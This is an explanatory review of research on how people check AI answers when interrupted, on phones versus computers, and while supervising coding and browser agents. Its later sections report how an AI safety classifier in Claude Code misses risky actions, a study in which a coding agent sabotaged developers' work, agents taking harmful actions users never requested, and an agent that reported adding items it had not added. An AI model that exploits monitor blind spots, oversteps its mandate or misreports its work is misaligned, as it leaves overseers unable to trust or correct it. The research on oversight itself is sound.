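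It is unclear whether an interruption causes more confusion when it resembles the main task. Altmann and colleagues tested something close to this by having some students copy letters that were also answers in the UNRAVEL task and others copy digits. The two groups made similar numbers of slips. Zahabi, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Interruption Similarity and Complexity on Assembly Operation Performance*, report that earlier studies contradict each other on the effects of both similarity and complexity. The effect of similarity may depend on whether the two tasks share only a few symbols or require people to remember the same kind of information. A manager who stops checking an £85 rate to answer a question about another customer's £80 rate could mix up the two, and an experiment that has people copy random letters would not reveal this kind of mistake.

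The effect of an interruption also depends on when it comes. If the manager can finish a line before answering a colleague, they may only have to remember the number of the next line. If they have just read the rate in the contract and not yet compared it with the invoice, they also have to remember the rate. Altmann and Trafton note that people in many experiments could choose a convenient moment to stop, which hides the effect of an interruption that gives them no choice.

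The type of task also matters. *A systematic review of the psychological literature on interruption* (Li, Magrabi and Coiera, 2012) examined 63 studies and divided clinical tasks into following a procedure, solving a problem and making a decision. Checking an AI output can involve all three. Going through an invoice line by line is a procedure, and the UNRAVEL results suggest that an interruption could make the manager skip a line. An interruption may do less harm to the decision about whether to send the invoice. In *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process*, an interruption did not make people's choices worse overall, and people seemed to remember some of what they had learned before it and use that when they resumed.

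Researchers who observe people at work can't easily record all these circumstances, as Magrabi, Li and colleagues (2010) note in *Why is it so difficult to measure the effects of interruptions*. They may therefore average harmful interruptions with harmless ones. Experiments can vary one circumstance at a time. To study how people check AI outputs, researchers could interrupt some reviewers between lines and others halfway through comparing a figure with its source, with and without a deadline. They would need to record which lines each reviewer checked afterwards.

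Some interruptions may help. Altmann and colleagues cite research suggesting that a brief break can prevent the vigilance decrement, because people have to turn their attention back to the task afterwards. A colleague's question could make the manager lose their place on the fortieth invoice but leave them more alert for the forty-first.

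## Do people check less carefully on a phone than on a computer?

The manager in the budget meeting reads the invoice on a phone, which could make errors easier to miss even without distractions. As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have assigned people to a phone or a computer and counted how many of a chatbot's errors they caught. The closest evidence comes from studies of fake news, phishing, reasoning puzzles and online surveys, so applying it to AI outputs is an inference. People were less careful on phones in some of these studies and more careful in others.

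### False news and phishing emails

Mengqi Liao, Cheng Chen, Jinping Wang and S. Shyam Sundar found both patterns in the same project, "Less vigilant in the mobile era?". According to *Slow the Scroll*, a summary on the Association of American Universities website, they first asked 116 online workers to go through ordinary emails, spam and misleading pictures on their own phone or computer. One picture showed a sign that seemed to offer free beer but, on a closer look, offered free wi-fi and cold beer. Phone users got through the material faster, but the researchers found few other differences.

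In the second experiment, 241 students read false news items and phishing emails. Phone users were less vigilant about the misinformation, especially if they used their phones out of habit. But computer users were more likely to click the malicious links in the phishing emails. AAU and Elon University, where Chen taught, report the direction of these differences but not their size.

The researchers could ask participants to use a particular device, but they couldn't assign phone habits, so they relied on participants' descriptions of their own phone use. People who habitually reach for a phone may differ from others in age, patience or interest in the news, so the result is better evidence about who is careless on a phone than about how years of phone use affect people.

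Eye-tracking studies also conflict. Figl, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Truth*, assigned 68 people to a phone or a computer in a laboratory and recorded their eye movements as they read news posts, some of them fake. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people using phones paid more attention to the posts. In *Living at the speed of mobile*, however, 64 people spent less time looking at news posts on phones than participants in a 2018 study had spent on desktop computers, though they were about as willing to click on the stories or share them. This second comparison is weaker because it draws on two separate studies, whose participants may have differed in more than their devices.

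Neither result shows how well people judged the posts. Someone may look longer at a small screen because the text is harder to read, and some of Manzey and colleagues' students looked at contradictory readings without taking them in. Figl and colleagues also prompted some people to think reflectively and others to think intuitively. The reflective prompt did not significantly reduce belief in fake news. The intuitive prompt tended to increase belief in true news more on phones than on computers. This does not necessarily mean better judgment, because people who became more willing to believe everything would also believe more of the true posts.

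### Refusing a link

Ilany-Tzur and Fink (2025), in *Device and risk-avoidance behavior in the context of cybersecurity phishing attacks*, also found that phone users were more likely to avoid risky links. They began with 499,781 requests for web addresses, made by phones and computers on 30 home networks during one week in 2020. A security company had rated each address for safety, and about 2.6% of the requests were for unsafe addresses. In the main estimate, the odds that a request was for a safe address were about four times as high on a phone as on a computer. Because unsafe requests were rare, a request from a phone was roughly a quarter as likely to be for an unsafe address as one from a computer.

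These people chose which device to use, and they may have used computers for riskier things, such as downloading free software. Phone apps also contact known addresses in the background without anyone tapping a link. The records can't show how much of the difference came from people's caution.

Ilany-Tzur and Fink therefore ran two experiments, with 257 and 256 online workers, and randomly assigned each worker to a phone or a computer. The workers answered questions about 12 pictures. Then an unrelated pop-up message asked them to click a link. The wording was always the same, but 30 people had rated some of the web addresses beforehand as looking riskier than others.

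When the address looked less risky, phone users were more likely than computer users to avoid the link. Their odds of avoiding it were 2.67 times as high in the first experiment and 4.43 times as high in the second. Odds ratios can make a difference sound bigger than it is. If 60% of computer users avoided the link, for example, these ratios would mean that 80% and 87% of phone users did. When the address looked riskier, the two groups did not differ significantly in either experiment.

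Phone users were therefore more willing to refuse a link, but there is no sign that they were better at recognising a dangerous one. Even computer users did not avoid the riskier-looking addresses significantly more often than the other addresses. In signal detection terms, phone users seem to have needed less suspicion before refusing a link, while sensitivity, the ability to tell dangerous links from safe ones, was poor on both devices.

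Ilany-Tzur and Fink argue that people find it harder to assess a risk on a phone and so act more cautiously. Ilany-Tzur told the trade publication IT Brew that overloaded people tend to avoid making decisions. This would fit Zhuo and colleagues' experiment, in which busy office workers ignored emails that seemed irrelevant to their job. However, in both experiments that used the picture task, making the task harder did not make people more likely to avoid the link, which counts against overload as the cause.

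Opening a link may also be more trouble on a phone. Ilany-Tzur and Fink reject this as a full explanation, because phone users should then have avoided the riskier-looking links more often than computer users too. Their argument depends on the gap between devices being wider for the less risky links, and the evidence for this is thin. The difference between the two gaps was significant only at the looser 10% level in the first experiment and was not significant in the second. Phone users may well have avoided both kinds of link more often, and the experiments may have had too few participants to confirm it.

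Liao prefers an explanation based on convenience. On a computer, a link opens in a new tab and the person seems to stay on the same screen, but on a phone they often have to switch to another app. Liao adds that computer users may feel protected by their antivirus software.

### When doing nothing is safe

If people are reluctant to tap links on a phone, they will be safer from phishing but will check AI answers less carefully. Someone who ignores the link under a chatbot's answer can still read the answer and may rely on it.

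| What the person has to do | Result of not tapping | What the evidence suggests about phones |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a phishing link | The fraud fails | People tap less often, which protects them |
| Doubt a false news item | The person may go on believing it | Mixed, with habitual phone users less vigilant |
| Open the source of an AI answer | An error that only the source reveals goes unnoticed | No direct test, but people probably tap less often |

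Phone users may be less inclined to follow things up, which would explain why Liao and colleagues found them both less vigilant about false news and less likely to click a phishing link. In a Pennsylvania State University article republished by AAU, Sundar suggested that phone users are less likely to pursue information if they have to switch apps, whereas people reading email on a computer are in "work mode" and may want to explore. That interest in exploring leads computer users to the phishing site, but it could also lead them to a page that contradicts a chatbot.

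Believing something is also different from deciding to verify it. A person can read every word of a chatbot's answer carefully on a phone and still accept a wrong date because nothing looks odd. The extra attention that Figl and colleagues observed on phones would help someone notice a garbled figure, but it wouldn't help the manager find an £85 rate that appears only in the contract.

The manager's invoice is somewhere between a phishing link and a chatbot's answer. The AI system can't send it until the manager taps a button, so doing nothing is safe for a while. But the manager has to bill the customer eventually, and on the phone, sending the invoice takes one tap while finding the contract takes several. A general reluctance to tap would delay the invoice, but a reluctance to leave the app wouldn't stop the manager from sending it unchecked.

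### The cost of leaving an app

To check a chatbot's claim on a phone, a person typically taps a reference, waits for a page to replace the conversation, looks for the relevant passage, and goes back to find the claim again. They have to remember the claim while reading the source, whereas on a computer they can put the claim and the source side by side. In Altmann and colleagues' experiment, interruptions of under three seconds were enough to make people lose their place, and switching apps can take that long. Switching apps may do less harm than those interruptions, though, because the person is still pursuing the same question.

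On a phone's touchscreen, people also usually can't preview a reference by hovering over it, so they have to tap it or do without the preview. The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study hovered over ChatGPT's references about twice as often as they clicked on them.

In *Page switching in mixed-device web surveys*, Baier and Fuchs (2020) used software to record when respondents to three web surveys left the questionnaire for another tab, window or app. Between 11% and 33% of respondents left at least once, depending on the survey. In all three, phone users were less than half as likely to leave as people on a computer or tablet. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for gender and, where these varied enough to matter, age and education.

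Baier and Fuchs also cite a study by Höhne and colleagues, in which 9.3% of phone users and 14.8% of computer users left the questionnaire. Phone users who left were away for an average of 105 seconds each time, and computer users for 161 seconds.

Respondents in Baier and Fuchs's surveys mostly chose their own devices. The researchers assigned devices in two of the surveys, but respondents often used a different one, as about a quarter did in one survey. Phone users may therefore have stayed on the page for reasons other than the effort of leaving it. For example, someone filling in a survey on a bus may have had less to look up than someone at a desk.

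The software recorded that a person had left the page but not why. Baier and Fuchs studied leaving as a form of multitasking and found no consistent relationship between it and the quality of people's answers. But people also leave a page to look for evidence. *Looking up Answers to Political Knowledge Questions in Web Surveys* (2020) reports that about 30% of respondents looked up answers online when a survey tested their political knowledge. Doing this inflates survey scores, but doing it with a chatbot's answer is a way of checking it. If phone users leave less often for both reasons, they will read fewer messages in the middle of a check but also open fewer sources.

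*Thinking Fast and Thinking Slow* (Figl and Remus, 2023) reviews 79 studies that compared devices and reports that people generally search for less additional information on phones. On phones, readers of news on social media click fewer related links, and shoppers click more often on the products that a website recommends. In one experiment, people who searched online for quiz answers did worse on phones than on laptops, yet tended to overestimate how well they did on phones. This experiment is some of the most relevant evidence because searching for a quiz answer is similar to verifying a chatbot's claim, although the participants had no AI answer to check.

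How much this matters depends on how often people would open sources on a computer. Suppose a person catches 30% of errors by reading the answer alone and 80% by also opening the source, and opens half as many sources on a phone as on a computer. The percentages here and in the table are invented.

| Person and device | Answers whose source they open | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Casual user, computer | 20% | 40% |
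| Casual user, phone | 10% | 35% |
| Careful reviewer, computer | 80% | 70% |
| Careful reviewer, phone | 40% | 50% |

The casual user loses five percentage points by switching to a phone. The careful reviewer loses 20, but still catches more on a phone than the casual user does on a computer. An experiment with ordinary chatbot users, who rarely open sources, could therefore find almost no difference between devices, but that would be weak evidence about professional reviewers.

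Correcting an error can also be awkward on a phone. Figl and Remus gave some of their participants a typing test, and the results were better on computers. Beck and colleagues' participants flagged fewer figures as wrong when they had to type in the correct figure, and a small keyboard might make people even more reluctant to flag errors.

### The person who picks up the phone

Some differences between devices disappear when people can't choose which one to use. Figl and Remus tested this with 823 students and 18 questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. One was how many of each animal Moses took on the ark. Many people answer two, although the ark was Noah's.

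One group of students chose their own device, and the researchers randomly assigned a second group to phones or computers. Everyone in a third group answered half of the questions on a phone and half on a computer.

| How students got their device | Correct on a phone | Correct on a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Chose it themselves (342 students) | 52.7% | 60.4% |
| Random assignment (171 students) | 59.0% | 59.4% |
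| Used both (310 students) | 59.2% | 59.5% |

Phone users did worse only when they had chosen the phone. Students who chose a phone also described themselves as more intuitive and less reflective than those who chose a computer. After the researchers adjusted for these self-descriptions and gender, the difference between devices was no longer significant. The experiment with random assignment was small and could have missed a gap of several points, but the results of the experiment in which everyone used both devices are consistent with a difference of at most about three points.

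One possible sign of haste on phones came from the group that used both devices. Students who gave the tempting wrong answer took an average of 39 seconds on a phone and 43 on a computer. The difference was significant in the researchers' main analysis (p = 0.012) but not in a simpler comparison (p = 0.09). Students were no faster on phones when they answered correctly, and they made no more mistakes on phones than on computers.

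These results count against the idea that simply holding a phone makes people think carelessly. They don't show that people check AI outputs equally well on both devices, because Figl and Remus deliberately removed most of the obstacles a phone user would face. The questions appeared in the same narrow layout on both devices and fitted on one screen. The students didn't have to search for anything, and the researchers excluded those who answered on a bus or train or while walking.

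Other experiments suggest that using a phone impairs performance more when the task is harder or the page fits the screen badly. Figl and Remus cite work by Ilany-Tzur and Fink in which people did worse on phones than on computers, but only under a high mental load. They also cite a study in which investors reading company disclosures showed worse judgement on a phone-sized screen than on either a larger screen or a phone version that needed less scrolling. A short chatbot answer may therefore be as easy to judge on a phone as on a computer, while a long contract could be much harder.

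### Surroundings and tasks

People take phones to places where they wouldn't use a computer. *Effects of Mobile versus PC Web on Survey Response Quality* reports an experiment in which researchers invited 1,390 people to answer a questionnaire on both a phone and a computer, in random order. This design comes close to separating the effect of the device from differences between the people who use it. The same people were more likely to have others around them and to be doing something else while answering on a phone than on a computer.

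This had little effect on their answers. They were at least as likely to answer thoughtfully and to disclose sensitive information on a phone as on a computer, but they had trouble setting a small slider and a date wheel to the values they wanted. The researchers concluded that people can give good answers on phones, even in distracting places, if the questions suit a small touchscreen.

Answering a survey is easier than checking an AI output, partly because respondents already know their own opinions and habits and don't have to compare them with a document. In earlier experiments, second tasks and interruptions did the most damage when people had to look for evidence or keep their place in a sequence. A questionnaire supplies each question in turn, so respondents don't have to keep their place. The survey results are good evidence that people on phones can pay attention, but weaker evidence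 that they would find the contract.

The experiment also let people choose their surroundings, so its result reflects both the phone and the circumstances in which people usually use one. To separate these effects for AI answers, researchers could randomly assign people a device and a quiet or busy room, then have everyone check the same set of right and wrong answers. If phone users caught fewer errors than computer users only in the busy room, the screen alone would not be the problem. Another group could see the relevant source passage directly under each answer. If this removed the gap between devices, the effort of leaving the app would probably explain it.

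Records of ordinary chatbot use can't show whether people check less carefully on phones, partly because people ask different things on each device. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, from January to September 2025. Software sorted the conversations by topic and purpose so that no researcher read them. On phones, health and fitness was the most common topic at every hour and in every month. On computers, the most common topic was work and careers between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., and technology at other times. None of the ten most common combinations of topic and purpose on phones involved work.

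The sample excluded people signed in through an employer's or school's account, so it provides little evidence about managers who approve invoices on a phone. Costa-Gomes and colleagues also rank the topics without giving their shares, so it's unclear how far health leads. Still, if a company found that phone users opened fewer sources, it couldn't tell from its records whether the cause was the phone or the kind of question people ask on it.

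The topic also affects how people can check the answers. A programmer at a computer can often run a chatbot's code to see whether it works. Someone who asks on a phone whether two medicines are safe together can't test the answer that way, and would have to open a source or ask a pharmacist. Checking an answer about health, the most common topic on phones, therefore usually means leaving the app. In *Health Check*, Microsoft researchers Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah later analysed more than half a million health conversations with Copilot from January 2026.

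## How well do people supervise AI agents while doing other work?

Chatbot users can choose when to check an answer, but an AI agent working in the background may need a decision at any moment, often while the person is busy with something else. Most of the findings below come from people supervising real or simulated AI agents, but the method for estimating how many agents one person can supervise comes from robotics.

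### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest test. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, in which they answered permission prompts while working in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured, and nothing dangerous ran if they approved.

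Only 143 users, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, a Claude Code feature in which software reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%, and its rate stayed the same regardless of session length.

People could still be useful as a second line of defence if they caught the commands that the software missed. The published figures imply that they rarely did:

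| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5% of those it allowed. If testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command, and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone.

With this many testers, chance is unlikely to have moved the 13.6% by more than two or three percentage points. The reason the figure is so low is less clear. The experiment had no comparison group that only read prompts, so we can't tell how many of the misses came from dividing attention between the prompts and the coding. The code also didn't belong to the testers, who might look harder at a command that could delete their own work. On the other hand, people who know that someone is evaluating them may be more careful than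 usual.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with both approval fatigue and the vigilance decrement, but it could also reflect which testers reached 50 prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt's position was random, and the testers who got that far may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Suppose that throughout a session, 60% of testers are careful and catch 25% of dangerous commands, while the other 40% are hasty and catch 5%. Early on, the group catches 17%. If only the hasty testers reach 50 prompts, the catch rate there is 5%, although nobody has become less careful.

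Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, since the article justifies making auto mode the default. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands or say how many testers encountered one late in a session. Its text calls the participants professional testers, but a chart caption, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them developers. Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

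Other research makes a low detection rate more believable. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that a coding agent had sabotaged their work. Even when a monitoring system displayed a warning, 56% accepted the malicious code.

### Approving almost everything

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. It gave a figure of 93% in an earlier post. A high approval rate can be consistent with careful review, because most prompts concern routine commands. If one prompt in 200 were for something the user didn't want, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%.

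The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, so they don't accept everything it shows them. Approval fatigue could explain the contrast, since plans are much rarer than permission prompts. But people can also find more to disagree with in a plan. They may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, while a command to list the files in a folder leaves little room for preference.

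Many people have turned off some of the permission prompts, which is the clearest sign that they find them a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without approval. Shell commands can do almost anything on a computer, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

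Some of these users may have accepted the risk, and others may just have been tired of clicking. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they decide on permission requests. How closely participants checked a request depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. A tool that offers to stop asking after someone has approved the same kind of command ten times may therefore be basing a permanent rule on careless approvals.

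### When the prompts are the only job

People refused actions far more often in a smaller experiment where they had no other work to do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

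One group of 34 people approved or denied every action, taking about eight seconds over each decision. They blocked 59.6% of the seven unauthorised actions, whereas Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands.

This group also let 94.1% of the necessary actions go ahead, a false alarm rate of 5.9%. Combined with their hit rate, that gives a sensitivity of about 1.8 and an acceptance threshold of about 0.7. Anthropic doesn't report false alarms for its testers. If the testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, close to the overall refusal rate in ordinary use, their sensitivity was about 0.8 and their threshold about 1.5. On that assumption, the testers were worse than this group at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, and also less inclined to suspect a command. Approving many prompts without reading them would produce the same figures.

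Having no other work is only one possible reason for the difference. Yan's participants saw a plain-language description with details such as the amount of money involved, while Anthropic's testers saw a command. In Yan's study, more than a third of the assistant's actions were unauthorised, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session, so the prevalence effect may have been much weaker for Yan's participants. They had also just answered questions about which actions they would allow, and 18 prompts are probably too few to cause much fatigue.

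It is also not always clear that approving an unauthorised action was a mistake. In the same group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked it to do this, but many travellers would welcome the call. Only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

Yan also tested two ways of reducing the number of prompts. In a second group, an AI model approved eight of the necessary actions itself and passed the other ten actions, including all seven unauthorised ones, to the person. People in this group blocked 53.9% of the unauthorised actions. There was no sign that having fewer decisions to make led them to decide more carefully.

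A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they chose whether the assistant could act always, only after asking, or never. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions it asked about. Overall they blocked about 40% of unauthorised actions, fewer than either of the other groups. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, but the experiment didn't test this. Yan also recruited some of this group later than the others, so people were not assigned to groups entirely at random.

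### Letting software review the agent

In Yan's second group, the AI model flagged every unauthorised action, but people approved nearly half of them. Users of Claude Code's auto mode usually don't get the chance to approve a flagged action, because auto mode blocks it and the agent then has to find another way or ask the user.

Anthropic says the check lets actions with little potential for harm, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, go ahead without review. For other actions, an AI model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't persuade it to approve an action. The model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If that decision is to block, the model reasons about the case before making a final decision.

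The second look reduces needless blocks but lets more harmful actions through. In Anthropic's tests of an earlier version, the share of harmless actions blocked fell from 8.5% to 0.4%, while the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. In signal detection terms, the second look raises the threshold for blocking an action.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might tell the agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes, and the model might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. An attentive user has an advantage because they know what they meant, while the software must infer it from a few messages.

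Anthropic later tightened the check, partly in response to tests in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The share of these attacks that the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so neither figure measures how often auto mode fails in daily use.

The company also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions themselves, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but an AI model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode. People who use auto mode may give their agents different work.

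Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems, even though people in one experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice makes more sense if users set aside other work and examine a few important commands, but Anthropic hasn't tested how well people do under those conditions.

Auto mode also returns control to the user after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user then has to start approving commands in the sessions where the agent has attempted the most questionable actions, perhaps after an hour of doing something else.

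### From approving to interrupting

People can supervise an agent without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

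Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users who approve every step have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, and their findings support the idea that experienced people supervise in several ways. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the aim as efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was right, which would not have helped with the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

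The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives less weight to the interruption figures and concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They still let about 91% of turns run without interrupting. Part of the increase could also come from longer turns. Someone who interrupts once every 20 minutes on average is nearly twice as likely to interrupt a four-minute turn as a two-minute one, even without watching more closely.

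Many interruptions are unrelated to catching errors. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. The figures therefore show that experienced users remain involved, but they don't measure what share of the agent's mistakes those users notice.

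### While the agent runs

A person has to know what an agent is doing to interrupt it at the right moment. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, which leaves too little time to do much else. The longest turns last more than 45 minutes, and people often can't tell in advance how long the wait will be.

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, call these short, unpredictable gaps "micro-waits". They interviewed 12 employees of a large technology company, nearly all of whom used AI agents several times a day, and asked them to recall their most recent waits. Ten said they often watched the agent, 11 switched to another work task and seven used their phones or social media. The same person could do all three on different occasions.

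Watching an agent sometimes helped. One person noticed that an agent was looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But most people found the agent's running record of its steps hard to follow, and one without a technical background simply trusted it. Another regularly didn't notice that an agent had finished, even while watching for it.

People who switched away often spent longer on the other task than they had intended and came back with little idea of what the agent had done. In memory-for-goals theory, the agent's work is a suspended task whose details fade from memory. The task also keeps changing while the person is away, so they may return to find 20 new actions, whereas a half-checked invoice would be just as they left it.

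Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, saw what this could lead to. They gave 12 people at a technology company three tasks to run at the same time with an agent that used a web browser. Leaving out runs that ended because of technical faults or lack of time, the results were:

| Task | Attempts that ended with a wrong result |
|---|---|
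| Put a particular pizza in an online shopping basket | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In the failed pizza order, the agent logged that it had added three items. The participant read this and believed it, although the basket in the browser contained only two. One participant said it was hard to go back and check something they hadn't looked at straight away.

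These results can't show how much harm came from running three tasks at once, because nobody did the tasks one at a time. The aquarium question was also hard in itself, and participants sometimes changed their minds about what counted as a correct answer.

### Doing sums beside an agent

*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled experiment. Thirty people did a demanding task, solving two-digit arithmetic problems for eight minutes at a time, while an agent copied scores from a reference table into a spreadsheet with three columns of 16 entries. The researchers had instructed the agent to put two random errors in each column after filling it.

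Participants earned one point for a correct sum and three for a correct spreadsheet entry, but lost 12 for a wrong entry. The researchers set the penalty this high after people in pilot tests overlooked errors with a smaller one. The agent's window was behind the one with the sums, and participants could switch between them at any time.

Each participant tried three displays. The first was an ordinary chat that listed the agent's messages. The second added a small window at the edge of the screen with short summaries of what the agent was doing. The third, called Sidekick, had a similar window with a small picture of the agent's screen and a background that changed from green to yellow, orange and red as problems built up. When the participant returned to the spreadsheet, Sidekick paused the agent and replayed what it had done, with a spoken summary.

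| Display | Average errors left in the spreadsheet | Switches to the agent's task | Seconds per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.51 | 13.3 | 12.8 |
| Chat and text summaries | 2.32 | 11.7 | 10.5 |
| Sidekick | 1.31 | 12.5 | 8.6 |

People left significantly fewer errors with Sidekick than with either of the other displays. The number and length of visits did not differ significantly between displays, and neither did arithmetic scores. So people didn't do better by watching the agent more or by neglecting their own work.

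The average scores suggest that about 39 of the 48 entries were filled in, both with the chat and with Sidekick. At two errors per column, the agent would have planted about five errors in those entries. That would mean people left roughly half of the errors uncorrected with the chat and a quarter with Sidekick. These are rough estimates, because some people may have left a column unfinished or typed entries themselves.

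The text summaries barely helped. Some participants found it impossible to read them while calculating, and one said that the window's unchanging colour made everything seem fine. A display that people can see but don't understand may therefore falsely reassure them.

It is less clear why Sidekick worked. Of the 30 participants, 21 praised the colours, but the window turned yellow only after the agent failed at more than three steps in a row. Two wrong scores in a column of 16 might not have triggered the yellow. The replay may have helped participants more in finding those errors, while the colours showed when the agent was stuck. Chang and colleagues tested all the features together, so they can't separate the two effects. Some participants found the display distracting and preferred the plain chat.

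Like Anthropic's experiment, this one had no group that supervised the agent without other work. People averaged 115 points when they did both tasks by hand, compared with 148 when they delegated the spreadsheet and used the chat display. They scored higher by delegating even though they caught only some of the agent's mistakes and the penalty for errors was heavy. This result depends on the scoring. If a wrong entry meant failing a student who had passed, most people would accept fewer completed sums in exchange for fewer errors.

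### How many agents can one person supervise?

Many developers start another agent while they wait for the first to finish. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly did this. Most ran two to four agents at once, most commonly three, and one had run eight. The developers sometimes failed to notice that an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer, and lost track of which agent was doing what.

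Robotics researchers faced the same question in the early 2000s, when robots became independent enough for one operator to manage several. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called fan-out. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give the formula, which in terms of AI agents is:

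number of agents = unattended running time / checking time + 1

Suppose each agent runs for six minutes without attention and then needs a two-minute check. While one agent runs, the person has time to check three others, so one person can keep 6/2 + 1 = 4 agents busy. With eight agents, the same eight-minute cycle leaves one minute for each check. If each check still takes two minutes, a full round takes 16 minutes, and each agent is idle for eight of them.

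Crandall and colleagues present the formula as an upper limit for identical robots that do separate jobs, and it assumes that the person does nothing else. Someone who supervises four such agents spends all eight minutes of each cycle checking. If they need half their time for their own work, they can supervise only two. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Supervising three agents would already keep the person busy 75% of the time.

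Another difficulty is that agents finish at irregular times. If the running and checking times vary randomly around the same averages, in the way simple queueing models assume, each of the four agents waits about two minutes on average before the person gets to it. Yet the person has nothing to check about a fifth of the time, because requests come in bunches with gaps between them.

Cummings and Mitchell include such delays in the formula by dividing the running time by the sum of the checking time and the waiting time. An interruption can also lengthen the check, because the person has to work out where they were. The table shows how interruptions and unnoticed requests change the original figure of four, using invented numbers for the extra minutes.

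| Situation | Calculation | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| No delays | 6/2 + 1 | 4 |
| Interruptions add one minute to each check | 6/3 + 1 | 3 |
| Each agent waits two minutes in a queue | 6/(2 + 2) + 1 | 2.5 |
| Both | 6/(3 + 2) + 1 | 2.2 |
| Both, and each request goes unnoticed for one minute | 6/(3 + 2 + 1) + 1 | 2 |

The lower rows are somewhat pessimistic, because the queue would be shorter with fewer agents. They still show how quickly small delays add up.

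In practice, the biggest problem may be that people don't notice when an agent needs them. Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones. In the busier of two sessions, delays lowered the formula's estimate of how many drones one person could handle by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. Most of the waiting happened because the person hadn't realised that a drone needed attention, even though they weren't doing anything else. The smallest reduction, 36%, came with software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds. Only three people tested each version of the software, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

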